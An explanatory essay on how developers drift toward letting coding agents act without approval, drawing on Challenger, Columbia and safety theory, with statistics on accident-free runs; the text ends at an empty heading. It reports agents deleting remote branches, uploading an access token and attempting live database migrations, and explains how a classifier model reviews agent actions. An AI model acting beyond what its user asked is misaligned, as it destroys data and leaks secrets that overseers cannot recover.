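# Normalization of deviance in developers' growing trust of unsupervised coding agents

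## Coding agents, approval prompts and the settings that remove them

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out software tasks by calling tools, such as a file editor, a command line or a web connection. Because these tools act on real files and live systems, an agent can ask the developer to approve an action before taking it, using an approval prompt. Agents also have settings, collectively called auto-approve, that let some or all actions run without a prompt. The concern is that developers gradually let more actions run unapproved while nothing goes wrong, and end up with a level of risk that nobody chose. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named the general process normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a departure from a standard as normal because no disaster follows it.

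### The agent loop

The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only produces text. To take an action, it writes a request in a fixed format, giving a tool's name and input, and ordinary software around the model determines what happens to the request. In Anthropic's toolkit for building on its agent, Claude Code, the software applies the session's permission mode, then looks for a rule that allows the request, and asks the user if neither settles the matter. The software returns the result or refusal to the model, which proposes the next step.

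Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a failing test in a program that dates invoices. The model requests the contents of two files, and the software returns them. The model then proposes an edit to three lines of one file. Depending on the settings, the software either writes the change to disk at once or shows it to the developer and waits. The model next proposes a shell command, a line of text that the operating system executes, to run the tests again. One test still fails because the program uses an old version of a date library. The model proposes a network call to download the newer version and runs the tests once more. They pass, and the model reports that it has finished.

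A colleague who reviews the change sees only three edited lines and a new version number. But the agent ran the tests on the developer's machine, with whatever access the developer had. If that access included the password to the live customer database, and the tests began by emptying the tables, the customers' records are gone even though the three lines are correct. The reviewer also wouldn't see the damage if the new library carried an installation script that copied the developer's passwords to an attacker's server. Willison notes that an agent with a shell can do anything the developer could do by typing a command.

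In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, John Hughes describes an internal log of incidents in which an agent deleted branches on a remote server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and attempted migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a live production database. He attributes all of them to a model that took more initiative than the user intended, and none of them would necessarily be visible in the finished code.

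### Levels of supervision

Makers of coding agents combine approval settings, which determine whether the agent asks before it acts, with a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials its actions can reach. Anthropic documents the two as independent in Claude Code, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* treats them as separate layers in Codex, its coding agent. Strict approval settings can therefore be combined with a loose sandbox, or the reverse, so the ranking below is only rough. The last column covers Deep Agents Code, an agent from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents.

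| Level, strictest first | Claude Code | Codex | Deep Agents Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt before every consequential action | Manual mode | `read-only` sandbox with `on-request` approvals | Manual (the default) |
| Allow rules: saved instructions that a kind of action needs no prompt | `permissions.allow` rules; `acceptEdits` mode for file edits | Rules file with "allow" and "prompt" entries | `--shell-allow-list`, for runs without a user |
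| Sandbox: free action inside a boundary | Bash sandbox with auto-allow | `workspace-write` with `on-request`, or "Ask for approval" (the default) | Remote `--sandbox`, which excludes Auto |
| Auto mode: a second model reviews risky actions | `auto` (the default) | Auto-review, or "Approve for me" | Auto |
| Bypass mode, often called YOLO mode: no review | `bypassPermissions` | Full access, or `--yolo` | YOLO |

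In late 2026, the three tools start at three different levels. Vorwerck (2026) wrote for Anthropic in August, in *Running auto mode in production*, that Claude Code's auto mode "is now the default setting". According to Anthropic's later documentation, auto mode is the default from version 2.1.283 for interactive sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code, on every subscription plan. Scripted runs still start in Manual mode, as do sessions in organizations for which Anthropic has applied its configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Codex starts in a sandbox and asks the user for approval to act outside it. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, recommends "Ask for approval" as the starting point for most tasks. In the ChatGPT desktop app, "Approve for me" and "Full access" appear in the menu only after the user enables them, and enabling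 a mode does not select it.

Under Manual mode, the developer in the invoice example would get separate prompts for the edit, the test command and the download, but none for reading files. Codex's `untrusted` policy was a close equivalent, prompting before every change even where the sandbox already permitted it. Daniel Vaughan (a writer on Codex, not the sociologist) reports in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) that OpenAI removed the policy in version 0.149.0, on 20 August 2026. For teams that want those checkpoints, he suggests rules that force a prompt before named commands such as `git push`.

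An allow rule lets Claude Code take one kind of action without asking for approval. With the rule `Bash(npm test)` in its settings, it runs that test command but still asks about others. A broader rule, `Bash(python*)`, allows any Python program, including one the model has just written, so Claude Code suspends such rules when a session enters auto mode and restores them when it leaves. The `acceptEdits` mode similarly allows file edits and common file commands, including `rm`, which deletes files, within the working directory. Developers can also write deny rules, which block matching actions in every mode.

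A sandbox makes many approval prompts unnecessary. Codex's default lets the agent read files across the machine but write only in the project and temporary directories, with no network access. The invoice edit and the tests would go through without a prompt, and the agent would stop only at the download. OpenAI calls this combination the "Auto" preset, which is confusing because the user still answers the remaining prompts and no second model is involved. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's Bash sandbox with auto-allow does something similar for shell commands, though file edits still need approval in Manual mode.

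In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews many of the actions that a developer would otherwise approve. Edits inside the project run without any review, but most other actions that could change something go to this model, called a classifier. It blocks actions that seem to exceed the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or result from hostile text the agent has read. When Claude Code itself sends requests to the classifier, it includes the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but removes tool results, so that a malicious web page cannot address the classifier directly. Approval prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The classifier sometimes blocks harmless actions and allows harmful ones, and Anthropic states that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

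Codex's version reviews fewer actions because the sandbox stays in place. A separate agent judges only requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and OpenAI says it considers the user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact. In the invoice task, it would review only the download. Deep Agents Code runs routine edits and read-only Git commands without review, and a model checks whether other actions match what the user asked for. LangChain describes its Auto setting as a heuristic for authorization and warns that it does not contain the agent as a sandbox does.

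In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents, including Codex. They also distinguish a boundary from a reviewer, separating enforcement by fixed code, which treats the same action the same way each time, from enforcement by a model, which may not. They found that the commercial agents tended to either prompt users frequently or rely on model reviewers that gave users little insight and little control.

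Bypass mode also removes the reviewer, but the protections that remain differ between products. In Claude Code, `bypassPermissions` (or the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`) leaves deny rules in force and still asks before a command that would delete the home directory or the root of the file system, although since version 2.1.311 a developer can turn off that prompt too. In Codex, setting approvals to `never` removes the prompts but keeps the sandbox. OpenAI reserves the term "full access" for `never` combined with an unrestricted sandbox setting. Anthropic specifies isolated containers or virtual machines for its bypass mode. In bypass mode, the invoice task could reach very little that belongs to the developer if it ran in a disposable container with no passwords and no network, but the same command could reach the customers' records if it ran on a laptop that stores the production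 password.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

An action is reversible if the developer can easily restore the earlier state, and irreversible if nobody can restore it. The usual example of a reversible action is an edit under version control, where software such as Git keeps a history of saved copies of the project and the developer can go back to the last one. Deleting a production database that has no backup is irreversible because no copy exists from which to rebuild it.

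Whether a developer can undo an agent's action depends as much on the surroundings as on the action itself. Git restores only what somebody has committed, meaning saved to its history, so it cannot recover an afternoon's uncommitted work that an agent has overwritten. A database with a nightly backup loses at most a day of data. A developer can cancel a leaked access token but cannot take back data that a thief has already copied with it. Of the risks that Willison names for unattended agents, a backup helps with deleted files but not with stolen secrets or an attack launched on a third party from the developer's machine.

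The makers have built this distinction into their settings. Hughes explains that in-project edits skip the classifier because developers can review them through version control. Unless the user has specifically authorized them, Claude Code's classifier blocks actions such as force pushes, which can overwrite shared history on a server, mass deletion in cloud storage, production migrations, and `terraform destroy`, which deletes the servers and databases that a configuration file describes. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code also checks whether any exists and passes the result to the classifier. On launch, OpenAI's Codex likewise recommends the writable sandbox for a folder under version control and read-only access for a folder without it. The sandbox also write-protects the directory where Git keeps its history.

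### Three standards

To call a setting a departure, one has to say what it departs from, and an agent's user has at least three candidates.

The most visible norm is the tool's default, which the maker sets and can change in an update. An employer's policy may be stricter or looser than the default. Administrators can remove auto mode or bypass mode from Claude Code for a whole organization. At the self-driving company Nuro, Vorwerck reports, engineers disliked the constant prompts, but the company could not approve skipping permissions outright because of the security and legal risk. OpenAI permits only the two sandboxed modes in its own use of Codex and turns Auto-review on. An OpenAI engineer using Auto-review therefore follows the employer's configuration but departs from the product's default.

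The remaining standard is the developer's own earlier practice, which often exists only as a habit. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll-software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If he stopped doing this, he would still be within Claude Code's default, and the only standard he had plainly abandoned would be his own. An update from the maker can also change a developer's practice. Developers who had always approved each action because Claude Code used to start that way now start in auto mode, unless they had saved Manual mode in a settings file.

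## How sociologists and accident researchers explain drift into unsafe practice

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance by studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986. The design standard explicitly ruled out hot-gas damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets, and engineers recorded the flights on which it occurred. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015; first published in 1996) traces how people at NASA came to accept the damage. Much of the evidence comes from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission.

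### The seals and the earlier flights

Each shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in steel segments, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary that served as its backup, sealed each "field joint" between segments. Similar rings sealed the joint at the nozzle, and putty shielded the rings from the heat.

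When Thiokol pressurized a case with water in 1977, the metal parts of the joint bent apart instead of closing on the rings as they were designed to. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that October that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the movement mattered, and the two organizations were still arguing about its size in August 1985.

NASA originally classified the joint as "Criticality 1R", meaning that its total failure could destroy the vehicle but it had a backup. In December 1982 Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had bent, and changed the classification to Criticality 1. Because NASA's rules required a backup, headquarters approved a waiver on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Several managers testified that they still expected the backup to work except when the parts fitted together unusually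 badly.

The Commission's report lists the damage flight by flight. These are the cases that mattered most, with the temperature of the joints at launch:

| Flight | Launch date | Joint temperature | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | 12 November 1981 | 70°F (21°C) | Hot gas eroded a primary ring in a field joint by 0.053 inch | Managers did not report it to the top-level review for the next flight |
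| STS 41-B | 3 February 1984 | 57°F (14°C) | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | NASA approved the next flight, accepting that some erosion might recur |
| STS 51-C | 24 January 1985 | 53°F (12°C) | Soot passed primary rings in both boosters, and heat reached a secondary ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" in substance, and flights continued |
| STS 51-B | 29 April 1985 | 75°F (24°C) | A primary nozzle ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inch; its backup lost 0.032 inch | Marshall imposed a launch constraint, then waived it flight by flight |
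| STS 61-A | 30 October 1985 | 75°F (24°C) | Nozzle erosion, and soot past rings in two field joints | The top-level review for the next flight did not discuss it |
| STS 51-L (Challenger) | 28 January 1986 | 31°F (−1°C) | A field joint in the right booster failed | |

The launch constraint of July 1985 looks like it should have stopped the flights, but Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row. Under Marshall's definition, an open problem with a critical part constrained launches until someone resolved it or gave sufficient reason to think it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy testified that in practice he had to present the latest observations at each flight's readiness review and show that the earlier reasoning still held. Officials above Marshall did not know the constraint existed.

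In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem, although its own task force was still looking for a fix. Brian Russell, the Thiokol engineer who drafted the request, told the Commission he did so because he "was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking staff recorded the problem as closed, which Mulloy said was an error, and the constraint did not come up at Challenger's readiness review.

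### The eve of the launch

On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was 26°F. Engineers at Thiokol's plant in Utah feared that the cold would slow the rings' response. In bench tests in 1985, Thiokol had moved a metal plate away from a ring to imitate the movement of the joint. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the plate. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

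A teleconference between Thiokol, Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center began at about 8:45 that evening. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F, their temperature on STS 51-C and the lowest so far. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol specialist on the seals, pointed to the jet-black soot he had seen in that flight's joints. Someone replied that STS 61-A had also leaked soot, at 75°F. NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he could not.

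The participants compared only the flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern by temperature. The Commission later added the undamaged flights and counted field-joint damage on three of the twenty flights at 66°F or above and on all four at 63°F or below. If nozzle joints are included, the Commission's table shows damage on ten of the twenty warmer flights. Cold was therefore a strong warning sign for field joints, the kind whose failure destroyed Challenger, but a much weaker one for O-ring damage in general, which most of the earlier reviews had discussed.

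George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said that he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch against the company's advice. Mulloy disputed the reasoning. Thiokol's managers asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. During the break, Jerald Mason, the most senior of them, asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launching.

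Lund told the Presidential Commission that the burden of proof had reversed. Thiokol normally had to show that its motor was ready to fly, but that night its staff tried to prove that the motor would fail, and they could not. Nobody passed the engineers' objections on to the two officials at the top of the shuttle program or to the launch director. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and all seven people aboard died.

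### Vaughan's decision sequence

For Vaughan, the teleconference was the last turn of a cycle that had begun years earlier. She found the same five steps each time the joint misbehaved. The flight of STS 41-B in early 1984 shows them clearly:

1. *A signal of potential danger.* Inspectors found charred O-rings in the recovered boosters.
2. *An official act that acknowledges the danger.* Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall opened a tracking record.
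3. *A review of the evidence.* Thiokol calculated that a jet of hot gas could remove at most 0.090 inch of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inch of simulated erosion had still sealed.
4. *An official act that accepts the risk.* Marshall recorded that the problem did not constrain future launches, and on 30 March the top-level review approved the next mission.
5. *A launch.* STS 41-C flew on 6 April 1984.

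STS 41-C returned with an eroded nozzle ring and signs of heat on a field-joint ring, and the cycle could start again. The process drifted because reviewers judged new damage by whether it went beyond what the previous review had accepted, and hardly anyone went back to the original requirement that gas should not reach the rings at all. Vaughan told Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

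The erosion figures support her account. In 1984 the margin between the worst predicted erosion and the worst tested erosion was about 5 percent. After the accident, Mulloy claimed in testimony that the margin was a factor of about two and a half. He compared the 0.125 inch that a ring could lose in tests and still seal with the worst damage seen in a field joint, 0.053 inch. But in April 1985 the nozzle ring of STS 51-B had lost 0.171 inch, far more than the model allowed. Thiokol and Marshall blamed a faulty leak check before launch, which had missed a ring that could not seal because putty hid the problem. They raised the pressure of the nozzle check from 100 to 200 pounds per square inch.

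Both organizations knew that the stronger check blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. Nozzle joints were damaged on 12 percent of flights at the original pressure, 56 percent after the first increase, and 88 percent after the second. Engineers had a sensible reason for each increase, since they needed to know that the primary ring could seal. But the increases made damage a normal finding after a flight.

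In a chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan explains why the warnings lost their force. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one without, which suggested that the last fix had worked. Others were weak because the circumstances looked unrepeatable. After STS 51-C, for example, Thiokol noted that the flight had experienced the worst temperature change in Florida's history. The rest became routine because they occurred so often.

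### Production pressure, work groups and structural secrecy

Vaughan explains why this growing acceptance met so little resistance by looking at NASA's circumstances. The agency was under production pressure, meaning demands for speed and output that make safety checks look like obstacles. It depended on Congress for annual funding and had promised frequent flights with limited resources. NASA still stopped the shuttle for obvious threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but not for ambiguous problems that the vehicle seemed to tolerate. On her account, schedule pressure mostly raised the amount of evidence needed to delay a launch.

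The work group's culture determined which evidence counted. The people at Thiokol and Marshall who dealt with the joint shared a history of tests, calculations and past decisions, and most of them came to the teleconference believing that some erosion was acceptable. They also strongly preferred quantitative data. Boisjoly's photographs of soot were physical evidence from an actual flight, but the group gave them little weight without a measured relation between temperature and leakage.

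Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way an organization's divisions keep warning signs from the people who could act on them, even when nobody is hiding anything. In February 1985 Thiokol prepared a detailed analysis of the damage to STS 51-C, and an 18-page version for a Marshall review named low temperature as a factor. The version presented at the top-level review on 21 February was a single chart that did not mention temperature. The teleconference also had no safety representative because, according to the Presidential Commission, no one thought to invite one.

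Structural secrecy only partly explains what happened at NASA. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a briefing that listed every known case of O-ring erosion, along with advice that it was safe to continue flying. The Commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight.

### Following the rules

The engineers Vaughan studied at NASA mostly followed the rules, whereas in the popular reading of normalization of deviance, people skip a rule because it is a nuisance, nothing bad happens, and skipping it comes to feel normal. Vaughan had started with the hypothesis that the engineers broke the rules. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she explains that she picked the three most controversial violations in the Commission's report as tests of misconduct and found "actions completely in accordance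 with NASA rules!" A waiver, for instance, was a formal procedure with paperwork and signatures. Her NASA chapter adds that staff were convinced they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed every procedure.

Her finding needs some qualification. The Commission noted that NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and that Marshall had not done so. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, testified that Marshall and headquarters had also bypassed his office when they reviewed the seals in the summer of 1985, instead of following the documented channels. These were breaches, though they concerned who was told about a decision more than how engineers reached it.

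The difference matters for catching drift early. Checking practice against the rules should reveal people who are cutting corners, but an organization of the kind Vaughan describes could pass that check because its files already record the accepted damage with a signed justification.

Vaughan also rejected the explanation that many people had drawn from the Commission's findings, that managers understood the danger and launched anyway because delay was expensive. She calls this amoral calculation. The Commission had concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position, against the views of their engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". Psych Safety, a site that summarizes safety research, describes Vaughan's alternative as a mistake that grew out of ordinary organizational life, in which no one knowingly risked lives.

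Some of what managers did at the time supports her. In January 1985 Mulloy asked for a recap of all the erosion, and that July he imposed the constraint himself, which would be odd for someone who wanted to hide the problem. L. Michael Weeks, who signed the 1983 waiver, recalled the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things" in the program, though he said this after the accident, when he had reason to say it.

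Other documents show that some insiders never came to see the damage as normal. On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly warned Lund in writing that a failed field joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, began a report with the word "HELP!" Their managers had read these warnings, but the Commission's report has no document showing that they believed them and weighed them against the schedule, which is the evidence needed to show calculation. Vaughan's account seems the better supported of the two on what the managers believed. Whether they should have believed it is a separate question, and critics have argued that calling a risk acceptable does not justify flying people on a part with clear signs of danger.

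### Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during its return to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. A piece of insulating foam from the external fuel tank had struck its wing at launch. Foam had damaged the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles since the first flight in 1981, which the design did not permit either. Because NASA had always planned to replace some tiles after each flight, it treated foam damage as maintenance from the start. Vaughan notes that foam strikes became worse over time, as the O-ring damage had, but did not produce a similar trail of memos from worried engineers.

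The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found a "pattern of acceptance" in which NASA tolerated foam damage without sufficient engineering justification. It concluded that NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident. The Rogers Commission, which investigated Challenger, had asked for a central safety office with direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency. NASA created an office at headquarters but left each space center with its own safety organization, funded by the activities it oversaw. NASA's budget rose after Challenger but was later cut, the agency again moved safety work to contractors, and the schedule for building the International Space Station renewed the pressure to launch on time. Many successful missions made the cuts look reasonable. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, had already compared this kind of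 inference from past success to Russian roulette.

Some of the same patterns appeared while Columbia was still in orbit. Engineers who wanted satellite images of the wing did not get them, partly because they had not made the request through the proper channel. Managers asked them to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, as Marshall's managers had asked Thiokol to do in 1986.

Columbia is only partly independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory, because she worked on the Board's staff and largely wrote the chapter of its report that compares the two accidents. But the history of foam strikes and the structure of the safety offices are matters of record, which anyone can check without accepting her interpretation.

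### Rasmussen, Snook and Dekker

In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained drift by picturing work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. The organization goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable to staff beyond the second, and accidents happen beyond the third, the boundary of acceptable performance.

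Within this space, people try out small variations in how they do their jobs. Managers push activity away from the economic boundary and workers push it away from excessive effort, so practice moves on average toward the third boundary. Safety campaigns push back, but the other two pressures continue. Rasmussen added that safeguards in several layers can hide the movement, because a breach of one layer has no visible effect while the others hold. He recommended making the boundary visible to workers and teaching them to cope near it, since he did not expect orders alone to keep them away for long.

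Rasmussen's model, unlike Vaughan's, explains why practice would move in a particular direction even when no one has seen an anomaly. It explains much less about how workers understand the change, since his diagram looks the same whether a migrating worker knows exactly how much safety margin is gone or has no idea.

*Friendly Fire* (2000), by the US Army officer and organizational scholar Scott Snook, examines how two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, killing 26 people. Written orders required fighters to sweep the no-fly zone before other aircraft entered, but the helicopter crews had become used to entering before the sweep and staying on the radio frequency meant for flights outside the zone. The fighter pilots expected to be the first in the area and mistook the helicopters for Iraqi ones.

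Snook attributes this to practical drift, the slow separation of everyday local practice from written procedure. Planners write rules for situations in which groups depend closely on one another. On most days the groups hardly interact, so the rules seem excessive, and each group adopts a way of working that suits its own task. The danger comes when the groups depend on one another again, because each expects the others to be following the written procedure. Unlike in Vaughan's account, people do stop following the rules, and the explanation doesn't depend on anyone having reviewed a danger signal. Snook adds the problem of coordination, since practices that are safe separately can be lethal together.

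Sidney Dekker, a safety scholar and former airline pilot, took the widest view in *Drift into Failure* (2011). One of his main cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California on 31 January 2000, killing 88 people, after the threads failed in a mechanism that controlled the tail. The airline had lengthened the interval between lubrications of this mechanism in several steps, from a few hundred flight hours in the mid-1980s to roughly 2,500 by 1996. The regulator accepted the changes, and each new interval became the baseline for the next.

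Dekker argues that in a case like this, scarce resources, small steps, uncertain technology and the relations between airline, manufacturer and regulator produce the failure together, so a search for the broken part or the bad decision misses what happened. He adds that the bodies meant to protect safety may also contribute, since their approval makes each step look sound. His account covers drift across several organizations better than the other three do. But it is so broad that it is hard to say what finding would count against it, because almost any accident in a large system involves scarcity and small steps.

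The accounts overlap, and a single accident can fit several of them. They do predict different traces, ideally ones that investigators could collect before anything goes wrong:

| Account | What moves practice | What would support it over the others |
|---|---|---|
| Vaughan | Reviews that accept each anomaly and set a new baseline | Signed decisions that accept growing deviations, by people who believe they are complying |
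| Rasmussen | Pressure from cost and effort | Practice that shifts when workload or budgets change, even where no anomaly has occurred |
| Snook | Local routines that suit local tasks | Groups that depart from a shared procedure while believing that the others follow it |
| Dekker | Interactions across a whole system | Small changes at several organizations, none of which is enough to explain the outcome |
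| Corner-cutting | Convenience | Breaches that people recognize as breaches and conceal from auditors |
| Amoral calculation | A deliberate trade of safety for gain | Records in which decision-makers estimate a serious danger and accept it for the sake of cost or schedule |

By these tests, the O-ring records fit Vaughan's account best, with production pressure of the kind Rasmussen describes in the background. Other settings may fit a different account better. For example, a lone developer who stops reading a coding agent's approval prompts has no review board to accept the risk, so Rasmussen's pull toward less effort fits that case more easily than Vaughan's sequence.

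### Hindsight and the value of adaptation

The most serious criticism of all these theories is that people identify drift only after an accident. Investigators always know the outcome, so they can pick out every memo that mentions the seal that failed and arrange those memos into a story of decline. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed how strongly knowing the outcome affects judgment. He gave people descriptions of historical episodes and told some of them how the episode had ended. Those people judged the reported ending more foreseeable than people who had not been told.

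The shuttle's record gives the criticism some support. Every mission flew with anomalies on many parts, and engineers accepted many of them without disaster. A study of only the O-rings and the foam cannot show how often accepted anomalies lead to an accident, or whether the decisions about these two differed from those about the rest.

Vaughan was aware of the problem of hindsight. Her NASA chapter warns against "the luxuries of retrospection", and she used documents from the time to reconstruct how each decision looked when it was made. Some of the Challenger evidence also does not depend on the outcome. Ray objected to the joint in 1977, Marshall defined what a launch constraint required in 1980, and the review papers would show the rise in accepted erosion even if Challenger had landed safely. Vaughan can therefore show that the standard moved, but not, from two accidents, how dangerous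 such drift usually is. To learn that, researchers would have to follow programs that drifted and never had an accident.

A related difficulty is deciding what counts as drift. An engineering team should change its limits as it learns from tests, and a test in which a badly damaged ring still seals is relevant information. The problem with the O-rings was that the limits changed faster than engineers' understanding of the joint improved. The Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol fully understood how the joint sealed, and the failure on STS 51-B had already shown that their model of erosion could be wrong by a wide margin.

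A second group of critics objects to the assumption that departures from procedure are a bad sign. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel and others distinguish work as planners imagine it from work as people do it, and they argue that the adjustments between the two are a main reason complex systems succeed so often. Rasmussen himself pointed out that "working to rule", doing exactly what the procedures require, is an effective substitute for a strike. The political scientist Todd La Porte, writing in the same NASA collection as Vaughan, finds that organizations with very good safety records let people make decisions locally, and he warns that they cannot be obsessed with safety at the expense of production. Columbia offers an example too, since insistence on the proper channel helped keep engineers from getting their images.

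This objection is strong against the popular reading, in which any gap between rule and practice is a step toward disaster. It is weaker against Vaughan, because the engineers she studied went wrong largely within the rules, and against Snook, who accepts that local routines usually make sense to the people who follow them. La Porte's reliable organizations are also unusually willing to reward people who discover and report errors. That condition was missing over northern Iraq, where the pilots who shot down the helicopters did not know that the crews habitually entered the zone early.

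## What a long run without accidents does and does not show

A developer who has let a coding agent work without approval prompts for several months usually has one main piece of evidence that it is safe, which is that nobody has noticed any harm. This incident-free streak is evidence, but its strength depends on how long it is, how rare accidents are, and whether future sessions will resemble past ones.

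### The rule of three

Suppose an agent destroys something unrecoverable once in 2,000 sessions on average. A developer who does not know this rate has run 750 sessions without such an accident, which is about fifteen weeks of work at ten sessions a day.

If every session has the same chance p of an accident, regardless of what happened in other sessions, then the chance that one session is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n sessions in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1/2,000 and n = 750, the developer had a 69 percent chance of a clean record, even though the agent will eventually destroy something if the developer keeps using it.

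The developer sees only the record and has to reason in the other direction, asking how high p could be. The usual convention is to find the rate at which so long a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who read reports of zero complications or who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves.

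For 750 clean sessions, the bound is 3/750, or 1 in 250. An agent with that accident rate would have eight times as many accidents as the one in the example, yet one developer in twenty would still see none in 750 sessions. Lowering the bound to 1 in 2,000 would take 6,000 clean sessions, or 600 working days at ten sessions a day.

Some software reports a higher bound. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that a standard two-sided 95 percent interval leaves 2.5 percent on each side. With zero events there is no lower side, so the interval has 97.5 percent confidence. The numerator rises from 3 to about 3.7, and the bound for 750 sessions becomes roughly 1 in 200.

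*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several of the rule's upper bounds gives an increasingly pessimistic estimate. If a developer uses two agents on each task, each with 750 clean sessions, adding their bounds gives 1 in 125, though both rates are unlikely to be at their limits.

More seriously, a session counts as clean when nobody noticed harm. Developers notice a deleted database but may miss a copied password. If they notice only half of all accidents, 750 apparently clean sessions provide only as much evidence as 375 sessions in which every accident would be noticed, and the upper bound on the accident rate rises to 1 in 125.

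### Starting from a stated belief

A developer deciding what to do next needs an estimate of the accident rate, and the rule of three gives only an upper limit. Bayesian statistics provides an estimate if the developer first states which rates seemed plausible before the run. A beta distribution, a curve over all rates between 0 and 1, is a convenient way to state this prior belief. The parameters of Beta(a, b) behave like counts of accidents and clean sessions, and its mean is a/(a + b). Each clean session adds 1 to b.

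Suppose the developer's prior for the accident rate per session is Beta(1, 499), which has a mean of 1 in 500 and carries about as much weight as 500 sessions of experience. After 750 clean sessions, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 1249), and its mean falls to 1 in 1,250. The developer should now be 95 percent sure that the rate is below about 1 in 420. But the chance of at least one accident in the next 750 sessions is 750/1,999, or 38 percent.

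Two other priors that statisticians use when they want to assume as little as possible give noticeably different answers from the same record:

| Prior | Mean rate after 750 clean sessions | 95% upper bound | Chance of an accident in the next 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 1 in 750 | 1 in 250 | 50% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 390 | 29% |
| Informative, Beta(1, 499) | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 420 | 38% |

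The uniform prior reproduces the rule of three, but it treats an accident rate above one half as being as likely as a rate below it, which nobody believes of a coding agent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* uses this kind of conflict between a prior and what people believe to argue for priors that include what people know. It also warns that a deliberately pessimistic bound can backfire when used in a later calculation.

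The drawback of an informative prior is that it strongly influences the estimate when data are scarce. A colleague who trusted the agent from the start, with a Beta(1, 4999) prior, would lower their estimate only from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 5,750 after the same 750 sessions. The two developers' estimates, which began ten times apart, would still differ by a factor of more than four, and neither developer could use the clean record to show that the other was wrong.

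### Forty developers with the same agent

Suppose forty developers each run 750 sessions with this agent. Together they run 30,000 sessions and should expect 15 accidents. Each developer has a 69 percent chance of having no accidents, so 27 or 28 of them will have none, about ten will have one, and about two will have more than one.

Most of the forty could therefore sincerely report that the agent has never harmed anything. Comparing records with two others would not help much, since there is a 32 percent chance that all three have clean records. But the chance that all forty do is about 1 in 3 million, so anyone who collects every record will almost certainly see the problem. If they find 15 accidents in 30,000 sessions, they can estimate that the rate is between about 1 in 3,600 and 1 in 1,200 sessions.

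The collection has to include developers who had accidents. If only those without accidents speak up, 27 developers can report 20,250 accident-free sessions, and the rule of three would put the accident rate below 1 in 6,750. The true rate is more than three times that bound. Someone who deleted a customer's data has good reasons not to describe it in the team's chat, and someone who stopped using the agent afterwards may no longer be there to ask.

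### Accidents with a shared cause

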